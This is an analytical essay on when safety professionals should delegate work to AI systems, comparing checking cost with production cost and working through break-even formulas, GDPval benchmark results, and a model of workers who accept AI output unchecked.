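# Deciding What Safety Work to Delegate to AI by Comparing the Cost of Checking with the Cost of Producing

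## What does the rule say, and which costs does it compare?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its best-known branch is technical alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much safety work lies outside that branch. Security engineers protect the computers that hold companies' most capable models, forecasters estimate when AI systems will gain particular abilities, and policy analysts advise governments on what to require of developers. People in these jobs can now hand much of their work to AI systems, and they must decide which parts.

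One proposed rule is to delegate a task to AI when a competent person can check the result with much less effort than it would take to produce it.

Three tasks will serve as examples. In the first, a company finds that one of its programs accepts file names from outside without inspecting them, so an attacker can request private files, including the company's trained models. An engineer must write a patch, a small code change that fixes the flaw. In the second, a research group wants a forecast of the probability that, by the end of 2028, some company will train a leading AI model with no human researcher taking part. In the third, a minister wants a memo on whether the law should give AI developers three days or fifteen to report a serious incident.

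An AI system can draft any of these in minutes and cheaply, but reading the draft still takes a person's time. In *Agentics*, a post about AI systems that write code, software company co-founder Clifford (2026) argues that these systems have sharply cut the cost of writing software, while the cost of verifying it has fallen more slowly and in many cases risen. A survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers in August 2025 fits this (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic, 2025). On average they used Claude, the company's own model, in 59% of their daily work, yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. They attributed the gap to the need to steer the model and validate its output. These are self-reports from people whose employer sells the product, and they concern models that are now more than a year old. Respondents may also have understood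 "fully delegate" differently, but the gap is wide.

Safety researchers have a further reason to use AI labour. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes a scenario in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI but safety researchers cannot use them. Slow human work then limits safety, and people must either hold back AI development a great deal or accept the danger. The speaker has alignment research in mind, but the same holds for patches and policy advice. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses the far end of delegation, which it calls deferring to AIs and which includes letting them manage outside risks and make strategic decisions. For that, the AIs must do well even on messy work that people find hard to check. The rule is more cautious because people delegate only work they can still check.

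### The costs

Production cost (P) is the number of hours a competent person would need to do the task without AI. Once an AI system has done the task, nobody can observe P, so it has to be estimated. P also depends on who would do the task. An engineer who knows the faulty program might write the patch in a day, while a newcomer might need a week.

Verification cost (V) is the number of human hours needed to check one AI output to a stated standard. The rule is based on the verification ratio (V/P), which is verification cost divided by production cost. A ratio of 0.05 means three minutes of checking for every hour the work itself would have taken, and a ratio of 1 means checking takes as long as doing the work.

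Briefing cost (B) is the number of human hours spent specifying the task and waiting for or steering the AI. One engineer whom Anthropic interviewed described a "cold start problem" in which the model starts with none of the engineer's extensive knowledge of how the team's code works, and writing that knowledge down can take longer than making the change. Another engineer seldom uses the model for tasks that take under ten minutes. The ratio leaves out B, which matters for short tasks. If a task takes ten minutes by hand and one minute to check, its ratio of 0.1 strongly favors delegation, but delegating it still loses time if explaining it takes fifteen minutes.

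All of these are measured in human hours. The comparison leaves out the AI's running time and price because they are usually small next to a professional's time. For this reason, *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a mathematical model of a worker who chooses whether to delegate, often sets the AI's cost of doing the task to zero. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how people and AI agents should pass work to one another, does count the computing the delegator needs to plan the handover. It adds this to the cost of negotiating, drawing up the terms and verifying the result, and calls the sum "delegation overhead", which is close to B + V. For small, routine, low-stakes tasks, this overhead can exceed the value of the task, so the paper advises doing them directly.

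### Checked to what standard?

V means nothing until someone has fixed the standard of checking. Suppose that writing the patch would take an engineer ten hours. A colleague could read the changed lines in fifteen minutes, see that the program now inspects file names, and approve. That gives a ratio of 0.025. The colleague could instead run the attack against the old version to make sure it works, run it against the new version to make sure it fails, try variants of the attack, search the rest of the program for the same mistake, and test that nothing else has broken. Say this takes six hours. The ratio is now 0.6, twenty-four times as high, and neither the patch nor P has changed. The quick read makes delegation look like an obvious bargain and the full review makes it look marginal. (The hours are invented, but a spread of this kind is easy to believe.)

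The cost of checking depends on how many errors the checker needs to catch. In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker chooses a verification effort s between 0 and 1. The chance of detecting an error rises with s, but ever more slowly; one form they use is 1 − e^(−αs), where α measures how good the worker is at finding errors. The cost of checking rises ever faster, for instance as s + s²/2. Early effort catches the obvious errors, while deeper checking requires recomputing the result independently, comparing it with outside sources or consulting an expert. If α is 3, a value chosen here only for illustration, the first half of the maximum effort costs 0.625 units and catches 78% of errors. The second half costs another 0.875 units and raises the total to 95%. Someone who counts only the cost of the first half but expects to catch 95% of errors will delegate too much.

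How far along the curve a checker should go depends on how much harm an error would do. *Automation and Validation* (Cook, 2025) contrasts a recommendation engine, where a bad suggestion loses a few sales, with a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. For software like the collision system, it may be worth writing a formal proof of correctness, which a computer can verify line by line, although such proofs are extremely tedious and expensive to write. If a ten-hour patch needed a formal proof, V could well exceed P.

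The standard also includes the checker's skill. A security engineer at Anthropic recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind a talented junior engineer might propose. Only someone with experience would have recognised the problem. An inexperienced reader might have spent the same time checking it and approved it.

For some work, no such standard is available. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls tasks "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" when they lack clear evaluation criteria and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. A plainer name is hard-to-check tasks. If no amount of reading establishes whether the work is right, V at that standard is undefined rather than large, and any ratio someone gives for it is the ratio for some easier check.

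### Asymmetry of verification

The rule is useful only because checking work can take less time than doing it. The AI researcher Jason Wei collects examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025) and calls the difference "asymmetry of verification". To solve a sudoku, a person has to try many candidates against the constraints, but checking a completed grid is trivial. Cook describes a related group of mathematical problems whose solutions come with a certificate, which is evidence that anyone can test with far less effort than finding the solution took. These checks are both quick and complete, whereas the fifteen-minute read of the patch was quick but incomplete.

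Other tasks take about the same time to check as to do. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers, where the obvious way to check the sum is to repeat the addition. He also includes some data-processing programs, since following someone else's code closely can take as long as writing one's own.

Other tasks take longer to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay, and Wei cites Brandolini's law, the quip that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. He also mentions a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but researchers would need years to test.

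Wei notes that engineers need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly verify that the site works. This example deserves some suspicion. A layperson can verify that the pages load and the photographs appear, but can't easily verify that private messages are hidden from strangers, and safety work is usually concerned with properties like privacy. The site is as easy to check as a sudoku only if the standard is that it appears to work.

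The three safety tasks also fall at different points on this scale. The patch can be nearly as easy to check as a sudoku or as laborious as the data-processing program, depending on the standard. The memo resembles the essay, but it also makes a recommendation that fact-checking can't settle. The forecast is somewhat like the diet, because anyone can state a number in a second but no one can check it against events until the end of 2028. Wei adds that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests beforehand, can make a task easier to check.

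His separate "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because training needs a fast and reliable signal of success. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, makes a similar prediction about jobs. In the 1980s, the best guide to which jobs computers would take over was whether someone could specify the work as a fixed procedure. With AI, he argues, the guide is whether someone can verify the result. Both are forecasts of what AI will become good at, not advice on what to delegate. If the forecasts are right, they do help the rule, since AI output should be most reliable on tasks that people can check easily. They also imply that it should be least reliable on tasks that are hard to check, such as writing policy memos.

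### Versions of the rule

An engineer in Anthropic's interviews gave the shortest version of the rule, praising Claude for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". LeadDev's *When you should delegate to AI (and when you shouldn't)* (2026), an article for software engineers, is stricter and recommends delegating only work that is verifiable, low-risk, boring and easy to define as done. Tomašev and colleagues would delegate work only if its outcome can be precisely verified. If work is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, they recommend splitting it until each piece can be tested. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* also considers the chance that the AI succeeds, and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the comparison to a whole economy.

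Clifford's version is a grid that compares the cost to implement a piece of code, meaning the time and expertise needed to produce it, with the cost to verify it.

| | Cheap to verify | Expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to implement** | Any approach will do | Take part in every step, and so build a detailed understanding of the code |
| **Expensive to implement** | Delegate freely | The trap: a strong temptation to let the AI try again and again |

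A developer can get trapped when a difficult piece of software might take weeks to write by hand but an AI agent might write it in an hour. Even a small chance of saving that much time tempts the developer to keep trying. But checking each attempt is as demanding as writing the code, and the developer has no idea where to look for errors, having skipped the thinking that writing it would have required.

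The grid shows the size of a task, which the ratio leaves out. A task that takes ten minutes to do and ten to check has a ratio of 1, and so does one that takes forty hours to do and forty to check. Delegating the small task wastes a few minutes at worst, but the large one is Clifford's trap.

Clifford also reports that he now rarely writes code by hand. When he doesn't delegate a task, he works through it with the AI and guides each structural decision, which he finds as mentally demanding as writing the code but faster. P counts the hours a task would take without AI, so when people would otherwise work alongside an AI system, P overstates what delegation saves and makes the ratio too favourable to delegation.

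All these versions assume that somebody does the check. In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker can also delegate without checking. This can be rational for the worker even when it harms the employer, because the worker bears the cost of checking while others bear much of the loss from errors. A low ratio makes an honest check practical without giving anyone a reason to do it.

### One task or many

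People use the ratio to decide whether to delegate a single task and to rank many tasks. For a single task, the ratio has to be low enough, so the person needs a threshold and a fair estimate of both costs. An engineer with one patch to write, for example, has to know whether V is closer to fifteen minutes or six hours.

Someone who orders many tasks can use rougher estimates. A security team with two hundred known holes, or a policy institute choosing which of its products to delegate first, needs to know only which tasks have lower ratios of V to P, and inflating every estimate by half leaves that order unchanged. But the task with the lowest ratio may not save the most hours. Leaving aside briefing and failed attempts, a task with P of 2 hours and V of 6 minutes has a ratio of 0.05 and saves 1.9 hours, while one with P of 100 hours and V of 50 hours has a ratio of 0.5 and saves 50 hours.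 Sorting by ratio puts the small task first, which makes sense if the team is short of time for checking, because the small task produces twenty hours of work for each hour of checking and the large one produces two. If the team has checkers to spare, it should start with the large task.

Some writers order whole fields in this way. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* scores areas of safety research partly on the quality of feedback, which is roughly how easy it is to tell whether the work succeeded. Its technical governance category includes forecasting, threat models and methods for verifying what AI hardware is running. The category gets three out of five, though the paper acknowledges that treating it as one field is an oversimplification. A method for verifying hardware may come with a test that gives an immediate result, unlike a forecast for 2028, so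 a score of three describes neither well.

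## When does checking cost less than doing the work oneself?

Delegation isn't always worthwhile when the ratio of V to P is below 1, because AI systems sometimes fail. A person who checks a bad output has spent time checking and still has to do the whole task. How low the ratio must be therefore depends on how often the AI succeeds.

### The break-even point

Suppose an engineer briefs the AI, checks the output, uses it if it meets the standard, and otherwise does the task by hand. She spends B + V whatever happens. With probability p she can stop there. With probability 1 − p she has to spend a further P. Her expected time is

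B + V + (1 − p)P

Without AI she would spend P. Delegation saves time only if the sum above is smaller than P, which simplifies to B + V < pP. Dividing by P gives

(B + V)/P < p

So the ratio, with briefing included, has to be lower than the success probability, not just lower than 1. An attempt takes B + V hours and saves P hours of work with probability p, so the average net saving is pP − B − V hours.

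The security patch would take an engineer ten hours to write herself. Briefing the AI would take half an hour and reviewing its patch thoroughly would take six, so the left-hand side is 0.65. If the AI writes a sound patch 80% of the time, the engineer spends 8.5 hours on average and saves 1.5. If it succeeds only half the time, she spends 11.5 hours on average and would do better to write the patch herself, even though reviewing takes only 60% as long as writing.

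When the verification ratio is very low, an AI system can be unreliable and still be useful. If briefing and checking together take 5% of the production time, delegation saves time even when nine outputs in ten are useless. This is why people can usefully set a weak model to work on a task with a quick and complete check, and throw away most of its output. At a ratio of 0.6, the AI has to be right most of the time. The ratio alone is a good guide when it is tiny or when p, the probability that an output is usable, is close to 1. Otherwise, p matters just as much, and it is usually harder to know in advance.

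### Trying again

After a bad output, the engineer can also ask the AI for another one. Suppose that every attempt costs B + V and succeeds with the same probability p, and that she gives up after n failures and does the task herself. She makes a second attempt with probability 1 − p, a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. Adding these up, she makes (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p attempts on average, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Her expected time is

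(B + V) × (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p + (1 − p)^n × P

As n grows, the chance that she has to do the task herself approaches zero, and the expected time approaches (B + V)/p. If the success probability is one in four, for instance, she needs four attempts on average.

If up to n attempts are allowed, the expected time equals (B + V)/p plus (1 − p)^n times P − (B + V)/p. With no attempts it is P, and each attempt allowed moves it a share p of the remaining distance to (B + V)/p. Every extra attempt therefore saves time if (B + V)/p is below P and wastes time if it is above P. (B + V)/p is below P exactly when (B + V)/P is below p, which is the condition for making a single attempt. On these assumptions, then, allowing retries can't make a task worth delegating if a single attempt wasn't worthwhile.

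The formula's weak point is that it keeps p constant. A failure is evidence that the task is beyond the model, so the next attempt will often have a lower chance of success. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the AI always succeeds on half of a team's tasks and never on the other half, and nobody can tell beforehand which are which. Each task takes ten hours by hand, and each attempt takes four. Allowing one attempt brings the average down to nine hours. With p fixed at 0.5, the formula gives 8.5 hours for up to two attempts, but the true figure is eleven, because the second attempt always fails. In other cases, a good correction can raise p, and a second check may be quicker than the first. It is safer to decide afresh before each attempt, comparing the hours that attempt will take with P times its current chance of success and ignoring the hours already spent. A developer in Clifford's trap,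 who keeps asking for one more version of a program that is hard to check, is in effect assuming that the tenth attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI estimated most of these quantities with *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that compares AI systems with professionals on realistic paid work. It includes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, including health care, finance and government. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files to consult, and the finished product that the professional delivered.

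OpenAI made 220 of the tasks public and ran its main comparisons on them. Other experts in the same occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader rated its deliverable better than the human expert's. Patwardhan and colleagues use this rate as the chance of success.

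The experts reported that the 220 tasks took 404 minutes each on average. Software timed the graders, who took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a question. At the median wages of the occupations, the work cost $361 and the review cost $86.

Patwardhan and colleagues then consider a professional who tries the model once, reviews the output and does the task personally if the output isn't good enough. The expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's running time, R the review time, w the win rate and H the expert's time. This is the expression derived above, with w for p, R for V, H for P, and M as the only part of B that they count. Their formula for n attempts also matches the one above. The table gives speeds relative to an unaided expert, so a figure below 1 means using the model was slower.

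| Model | Win rate | Model's running time only | One attempt, then by hand | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Using GPT-4o slows an expert down once she has to review its output and redo the failures, even though the model runs 327 times as fast as she works. Reviewing an output takes her 109 minutes and doing the task herself takes 404, so a model must succeed on more than about 27% of tasks (109/404) to save her time. GPT-4o succeeded less than half that often. o4-mini was just above the break-even rate and saved about six minutes per task, while GPT-5 saved about 44.

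The last column is consistent with the argument about retrying. Its figures match the limit of unlimited attempts, and they are better than the single-attempt figures for the three models above 27% and worse for the one below. A professional who kept retrying GPT-4o until it produced an acceptable deliverable would need eight attempts on average and nearly fifteen hours (calculated from the paper's averages), mostly spent reading bad drafts. The pattern is the same in dollars, with a break-even at 24%. GPT-4o was the most expensive model to use, although it was by far the cheapest to run. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a more general version of this point at the model's launch in September 2026, saying that buyers should look at the price per task because a cheap model may need dozens of retries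 and human corrections.

How much time GPT-5 saves depends on what counts as success. A deliverable that loses to the work of a very experienced professional may still be usable. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to judge the deliverables that had lost, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", about 48% were acceptable but weaker than the human's, and about 23% favored the model's version. If the professional only needs something usable, GPT-5's success probability rises from 39% to roughly 82%, and trying it once makes her about 2.2 times as fast instead of 1.12 times. The 82% and 2.2 figures are calculated rather than measured, and they apply ratings of the losing deliverables to the whole set. A safety team would have to decide which standard of success applies before using any published win rate.

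### Newer models

Scores have risen a great deal since GPT-5 was released in August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives figures for "wins or ties" against the expert. The first two columns below are OpenAI's. The other two are calculated using the 2025 averages of 404 and 109 minutes, and they leave out running time.

| Model | Wins or ties | One attempt, then by hand | Unlimited attempts |
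|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 170 minutes (2.4×) | 128 minutes (3.1×) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 178 minutes (2.3×) | 131 minutes (3.1×) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 189 minutes (2.1×) | 136 minutes (3.0×) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 241 minutes (1.7×) | 162 minutes (2.5×) |

All four are far above the 27% line, so delegation saves time on tasks like these. How much it saves depends increasingly on how long checking takes. With GPT-5, review took up about 30% of the professional's expected time, and most of the rest went on redoing failures. With GPT-5.5, review takes up 64%. A model that never failed would still leave 109 minutes of review, so it could make the professional at most 3.7 times as fast unless review itself got faster.

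The recomputation is rough. It counts ties, whereas Patwardhan and colleagues define their win rate as the share of outputs rated better than the human deliverable. A tie with an expert is surely good enough for most purposes, but part of the rise since GPT-5 could come from the change in definition. OpenAI also measured its own models' scores at their highest reasoning setting. Nobody has published the time graders needed for the newer outputs. An output without obvious faults could take longer to review than a bad one, because the grader can't stop reading early.

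More recent models have no comparable score. For the July launch, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives only results on GDPval-AA, a version of the test adapted by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. These are Elo ratings, which rank models against one another, so a professional can't tell from them how often she could accept the output. TechRepublic noted that GDPval was also missing from the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra. On GDPval-AA, OpenAI puts GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the July release, about 254 points above GPT-5.5. On the usual Elo scale, that means Sol's output would be better in about 81% of pairings. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Astra about 45 points below Sol but still well above GPT-5.5. So p has probably risen since April on this kind of work, but the ratings don't give a value of p for the formula.

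A success rate also applies only to the kind of tasks it was measured on. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models in the fields where they expect the most capable AI to be most valuable, including cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, and the best model scored 12%. A benchmark average is not necessarily a success rate, but if this one were, a seven-hour task would be worth delegating only if briefing and checking together took less than about fifty minutes. The security patch and the forecast about AI research resemble the GDPx tasks at least as much as they resemble the office work in GDPval, so an estimate of 85% for either would need its own evidence.

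### Mollick's equation

Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, describes the same trade-off for managers in his newsletter One Useful Thing and calls it the "Equation of Agentic Work". Its three variables are Human Baseline Time, which is how long the task would take the person (P); Probability of Success (p); and AI Process Time, which is how long the person needs to request, wait for and evaluate an output (B + V).

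Mollick gives the example of a task that takes an hour by hand and half an hour to check, and advises delegating it only if the AI is very likely to succeed. His advice is sound, because the formula puts the break-even at a 50% chance of success before counting the time to write the prompt. At 70%, delegating saves twelve minutes on average, which writing a careful prompt would use up. If the task takes ten hours by hand, he says, several hours of working with the AI could be worth it. Spending three hours that way would require a chance of success above 30%.

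Mollick's main example uses GDPval. He combines seven hours for the expert's work, one hour for checking, and the 72% of comparisons in which GPT-5.2 tied or beat the expert, and concludes that delegating every task this way would save three hours per task on average. These inputs actually give a saving of about four hours, because one hour of checking plus a 28% chance of seven hours' work comes to 2.96 hours. An hour of prompting per task would account for the difference. Mollick mentions that prompts take time to write but gives no figure.

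The measured times give a saving much closer to Mollick's three hours. With 404 minutes of work, 109 minutes of review and a 72% success rate, the expected time is 222 minutes, which saves 182 minutes, or almost exactly three hours. His one hour of checking is too low, but readers could easily take that as the typical review time, because Patwardhan and colleagues write in their main text that each comparison took "over an hour" and give the average of 109 minutes in their appendix.

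He also suggests improving the odds by giving better instructions, getting better at feedback, and making outputs easier to evaluate. By the formula, raising p by one percentage point saves about four minutes on a 404-minute task, so an extra fifteen minutes of briefing is worthwhile if it raises p by about four points. Patwardhan and colleagues found evidence that briefing matters. GPT-5 did worse when they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find data and how to approach the problem. They also wrote a general prompt telling the model to check its work and formatting, which raised the rate at which graders preferred its output by five points. That gain is worth about twenty minutes a task, and the prompt takes the professional almost no time because it can be reused for every task.

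One reader of Mollick's post objected that the equation treats all this time as overhead. The reader argued that explaining an idea to someone else often leads the manager to rethink it, and that evaluating results always does. The objection is fair for a policy memo, since an analyst may discover what she wants to recommend only while writing the brief, but it is weaker for a patch, where the engineer already knows what the code should do.

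### Where the estimates could be wrong

The formula for the expected time assumes that the checker accepts every output that meets the standard and rejects every one that doesn't. A lower effective p accounts for the time wasted when the checker rejects good outputs, but the formula leaves out the harm done by accepting bad ones.

It also assumes that a failed output is worthless and that the professional starts again, when she could often repair it. If repairs took half as long as the original task, GPT-5 would have made the professionals in GDPval about 1.7 times as fast with one attempt. (Half is an invented figure, but it seems plausible given how many of the losing deliverables were acceptable.) Repairing can also take longer than starting again, particularly in code, where the engineer must work out what the AI's code was meant to do.

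The 404-minute average comes from the experts' own reports of how long their work took. Other professionals in the same occupations reviewed the figures and corrected errors, but nobody timed the work, and Patwardhan and colleagues accept that the experts may have over- or underestimated. If the true average were 300 minutes, the break-even would rise from 27% to 36%, and GPT-5's advantage would shrink to about four minutes. An error of that size matters much less at 2026 success rates, since GPT-5.5 would still save more than two hours.

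The review time was measured on a different task from the one the formula describes. The graders ranked two or more deliverables and wrote detailed justifications. An engineer or analyst who had commissioned the work would read only one output and would already know the background, so she might need less than 109 minutes. But the graders also had an expert's finished version to compare against, which someone who delegates a task does not. A missing objection in a memo is much easier to notice when another memo on the same question contains it. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

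GDPval includes almost no briefing time, because the requests were already written and the study counts only the model's running time. Real tasks come with less explanation. Half an hour of briefing per task would have cut GPT-5's time saving from 44 minutes to 14, and an hour would have made delegating slower than doing the task oneself.

A professional's own work often needs review too, by herself or by a supervisor. Patwardhan and colleagues leave this out, which makes delegation look less favorable. Suppose a colleague would also spend V reviewing a human-written version. Doing the task without AI then takes P + V, as does redoing it after a failure, so the condition for delegating becomes (B + V)/(P + V) < p. This lowers the break-even value of p from 27% to 21% for GDPval, and from 65% to 41% for the ten-hour patch with its six-hour review. Security teams commonly require a second person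 to approve any change to important code, so the lower figure is more realistic for them.

The savings in the table come from multiplying the average failure rate by the average task length, which understates the time spent redoing failed work when failures fall mostly on long tasks. For example, if a two-hour task has a 60% chance of success and a twelve-hour task has a 20% chance, the average length is seven hours and the average failure rate is 60%. Multiplying these gives 4.2 hours of redone work per task, but the true figure is 5.2. Win rates in the study were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Half of the 220 tasks took the experts five hours or less, but the longest took a hundred, so a few long tasks pull up the mean. The savings are also calculated as if the professional delegated every task. One who delegated only the tasks above their own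 break-even points would do better than the table suggests, if she could tell which they were.

Patwardhan and colleagues warn that their analysis doesn't capture the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields can be out of proportion to the cost of the work. This matters more for safety work than for most of the jobs they studied. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing deliverables were "catastrophic", which includes things like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. With a 39% win rate, that is a little under 2% of everything the model produced. The formula counts such an output as 404 minutes of redone work, the same as a badly formatted slide deck.

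## How does the rule change when checks miss errors and errors do harm?

Accounting for the harm from missed errors requires two more quantities. The detection rate (d) is the chance that a check catches a faulty output. The loss from a missed error (L) is the harm done when someone accepts a faulty output, converted into hours to match P and V.

If an hour of the engineer's time costs $100, a $50,000 clean-up is a loss of 500 hours. L is an average over everything that might follow, and most flawed patches are never attacked. If one flawed patch in a thousand leads to a theft that causes the company a loss equivalent to a million hours, L is 1,000 hours. Nobody can estimate L precisely. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, describes the same difficulty in factories, where damage to a company's reputation dominates the cost of letting a bad part through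 and is hard to quantify. The comparison below needs only a rough range for L.

### Three options

An engineer can do a task herself, delegate it and check the output, or delegate it and accept the output unread. Leaving out the briefing cost B for simplicity, since it would add the same amount to both kinds of delegation, the expected costs in hours are:

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do it oneself | P |
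| Delegate and check | V + (1 − p)dP + (1 − p)(1 − d)L |
| Delegate without checking | (1 − p)L |

If she checks the output, she always spends V. With probability (1 − p)d the output is faulty and she notices, so she does the task herself. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it is faulty and she misses the fault, which causes a loss of L.

Suppose a task takes 10 hours by hand and 2 hours to check, the AI succeeds 80% of the time, and a check catches 90% of faulty outputs. Out of 100 outputs, 80 are sound, 18 are faulty and caught, and 2 are faulty and missed. If L is the harm from using one faulty output, measured in hours, the expected total per delegated task is 2 + 1.8 + 0.02L hours with a check and 0.2L hours without one.

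| Loss from a missed error | Do it oneself | Delegate and check | Delegate without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 10 | 3.9 | 1 |
| 21 hours | 10 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 100 hours | 10 | 5.8 | 20 |
| 310 hours | 10 | 10 | 62 |
| 1,000 hours | 10 | 23.8 | 200 |

Delegating without checking gives the lowest total in hours, counting harm, when L is below about 21 hours. Delegating with a check gives the lowest total when L is between 21 and 310 hours, and doing the task oneself does when L is above 310. The verification ratio is 0.2 in every row.

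In general, a check is worth making when L is greater than P + V/((1 − p)d). P appears in this limit because an engineer who finds a fault then has to spend P hours redoing the work. If the fault would cause less harm than that, she is better off not knowing about it. Delegating with a check beats doing the task by hand when L is less than

(P − V − (1 − p)dP) / ((1 − p)(1 − d))

The upper limit depends much more on the detection rate than on checking time. Halving V from two hours to one raises the limit from 310 to 360 hours, while halving the share of faults the check misses, by raising d from 0.9 to 0.95, raises it to 610. The limit is about 3,000 hours if the check catches 99% of faults and 70 if it catches half.

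Accounting for missed errors and the harm they do can reverse the rule's advice. Suppose a four-hour check catches 99% of faults. It doubles the ratio of checking time to production time to 0.4, which makes the task look like a worse candidate for delegation, but it also raises the upper limit from 310 hours to about 2,000. When errors do a lot of harm, delegation is acceptable only with the slower check.

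More reliable models raise both limits. If the AI succeeds 95% of the time and nothing else changes, checking is worthwhile only above about 54 hours, and delegating with a check remains better than doing the task by hand up to about 1,500 hours.

### People make mistakes too

The comparison so far assumes the engineer makes no mistakes. If she gets the task wrong 2% of the time, doing it herself costs 10 + 0.02L. The cost of delegating with a check rises to 3.8 + 0.0236L, because she also sometimes fails when she redoes a rejected output. The upper limit on L rises from 310 hours to about 1,720.

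The limit moves this far because both options now leave some errors behind, and only the difference between them counts. When she works by hand, 2% of the finished work is faulty, compared with 2.36% under checked delegation. Delegating therefore saves 6.2 hours and adds 0.36 percentage points of risk. If her own error rate were above about 2.4%, checked delegation would leave fewer errors than working by hand, and there would be no upper limit. Someone who leaves out the human error rate is assuming that people make no mistakes, and will keep doing some work by hand that checked delegation would do at least as safely.

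But teams can also check human work. If a colleague reviews the engineer's own patches with the same two-hour check and 90% detection rate, only about 0.24% of them end up faulty, and each takes just over 12 hours. When colleagues also review redone work, writing the patch by hand becomes the best option again once a faulty patch would do more than roughly 440 hours of harm. Security teams usually require such a review, so they should use the limit of 440 hours rather than 1,720.

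These figures also assume that a missed AI error does as much harm as a missed human one. If the AI's errors tend to be worse, L should be larger in the terms for faulty AI outputs than in the term for human mistakes.

### The worker's choice and the institution's loss

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Huang and colleagues model how a person who doesn't bear the whole loss chooses among the three options.

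A worker in the model chooses how much effort to spend on checking and the probability of delegating a task. She gains when the task succeeds and loses when it fails, and her own effort reduces her net gain. The task succeeds if she does it correctly, if the AI does it correctly, or if the AI fails and she notices and redoes it correctly.

Because checking has diminishing returns, a person who delegates work to an AI keeps checking it until the errors she would catch by continuing are no longer worth the effort. If even a little checking isn't worth the effort, she doesn't check at all. That happens when she is poor at finding errors, when the AI rarely fails, or when failure does her little harm.

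Her choice about delegation, by contrast, is all or nothing. For a given checking effort, delegating each additional 1% of the work changes her payoff by the same amount, so she delegates everything if that amount is positive and nothing if it is negative. Workers therefore fall into three groups: those who work by hand, those who delegate and check, and those who delegate without checking. A small difference in ability can move a worker from one group to another.

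The institution that employs the worker weighs success and effort differently than she does. In Huang and colleagues' numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the institution gives her effort only 30% of the weight she gives it. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If the task takes her 2 units of effort by hand, delegating without checking saves her those 2 units and lowers her expected reward by 1.4, so she delegates. The institution loses 2.6 units of expected value and gains only 0.6 from her saved effort. It ends up 2 units worse off, even though she made the best choice for herself, without bias or misjudgement.

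The next table shows how abruptly the institution's value can change. The values are calculated from the model's formulas using the settings of that example.

| Small change | What the worker does | Value to the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Effort by hand rises from 1.35 to 1.45 units | Switches from manual work to unchecked delegation | Falls from 7.1 to 4.9 |
| The AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70% | Switches from manual work to unchecked delegation | Falls from 7.2 to 6.2 |
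| The worker's skill at finding errors (α) rises from 0.24 to 0.26 | Switches from manual work to delegation with a light check | Falls from 7.1 to 6.3 |

The last two rows are surprising because something has improved in each. In one row, the AI is better, so a worker who checks badly is tempted to stop doing the work herself. In the other, the worker is a slightly better checker and now finds delegation worthwhile, but her light check catches only 23% of the AI's errors.

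The exact sizes of these effects mean little, since Huang and colleagues picked the settings to make them visible. The sudden switches also depend partly on the model's simple form. When they add a cost that grows increasingly fast as the worker delegates more, some workers delegate only part of their work and the switches become gradual. The harm to the institution remains in this and the other variants they try, but it shrinks when the institution can observe checking effort and pays for it.

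The same conflict arises in the ten-hour task. Suppose a missed error would lose the company 200 hours, and the engineer bears a tenth of that through blame and overtime. Her own L is 20 hours, just under the lower limit, so she loses 4 hours on average if she accepts the output unread and 4.2 if she checks it. The company loses 40 hours on average if she accepts it unread and 7.8 if she checks it.

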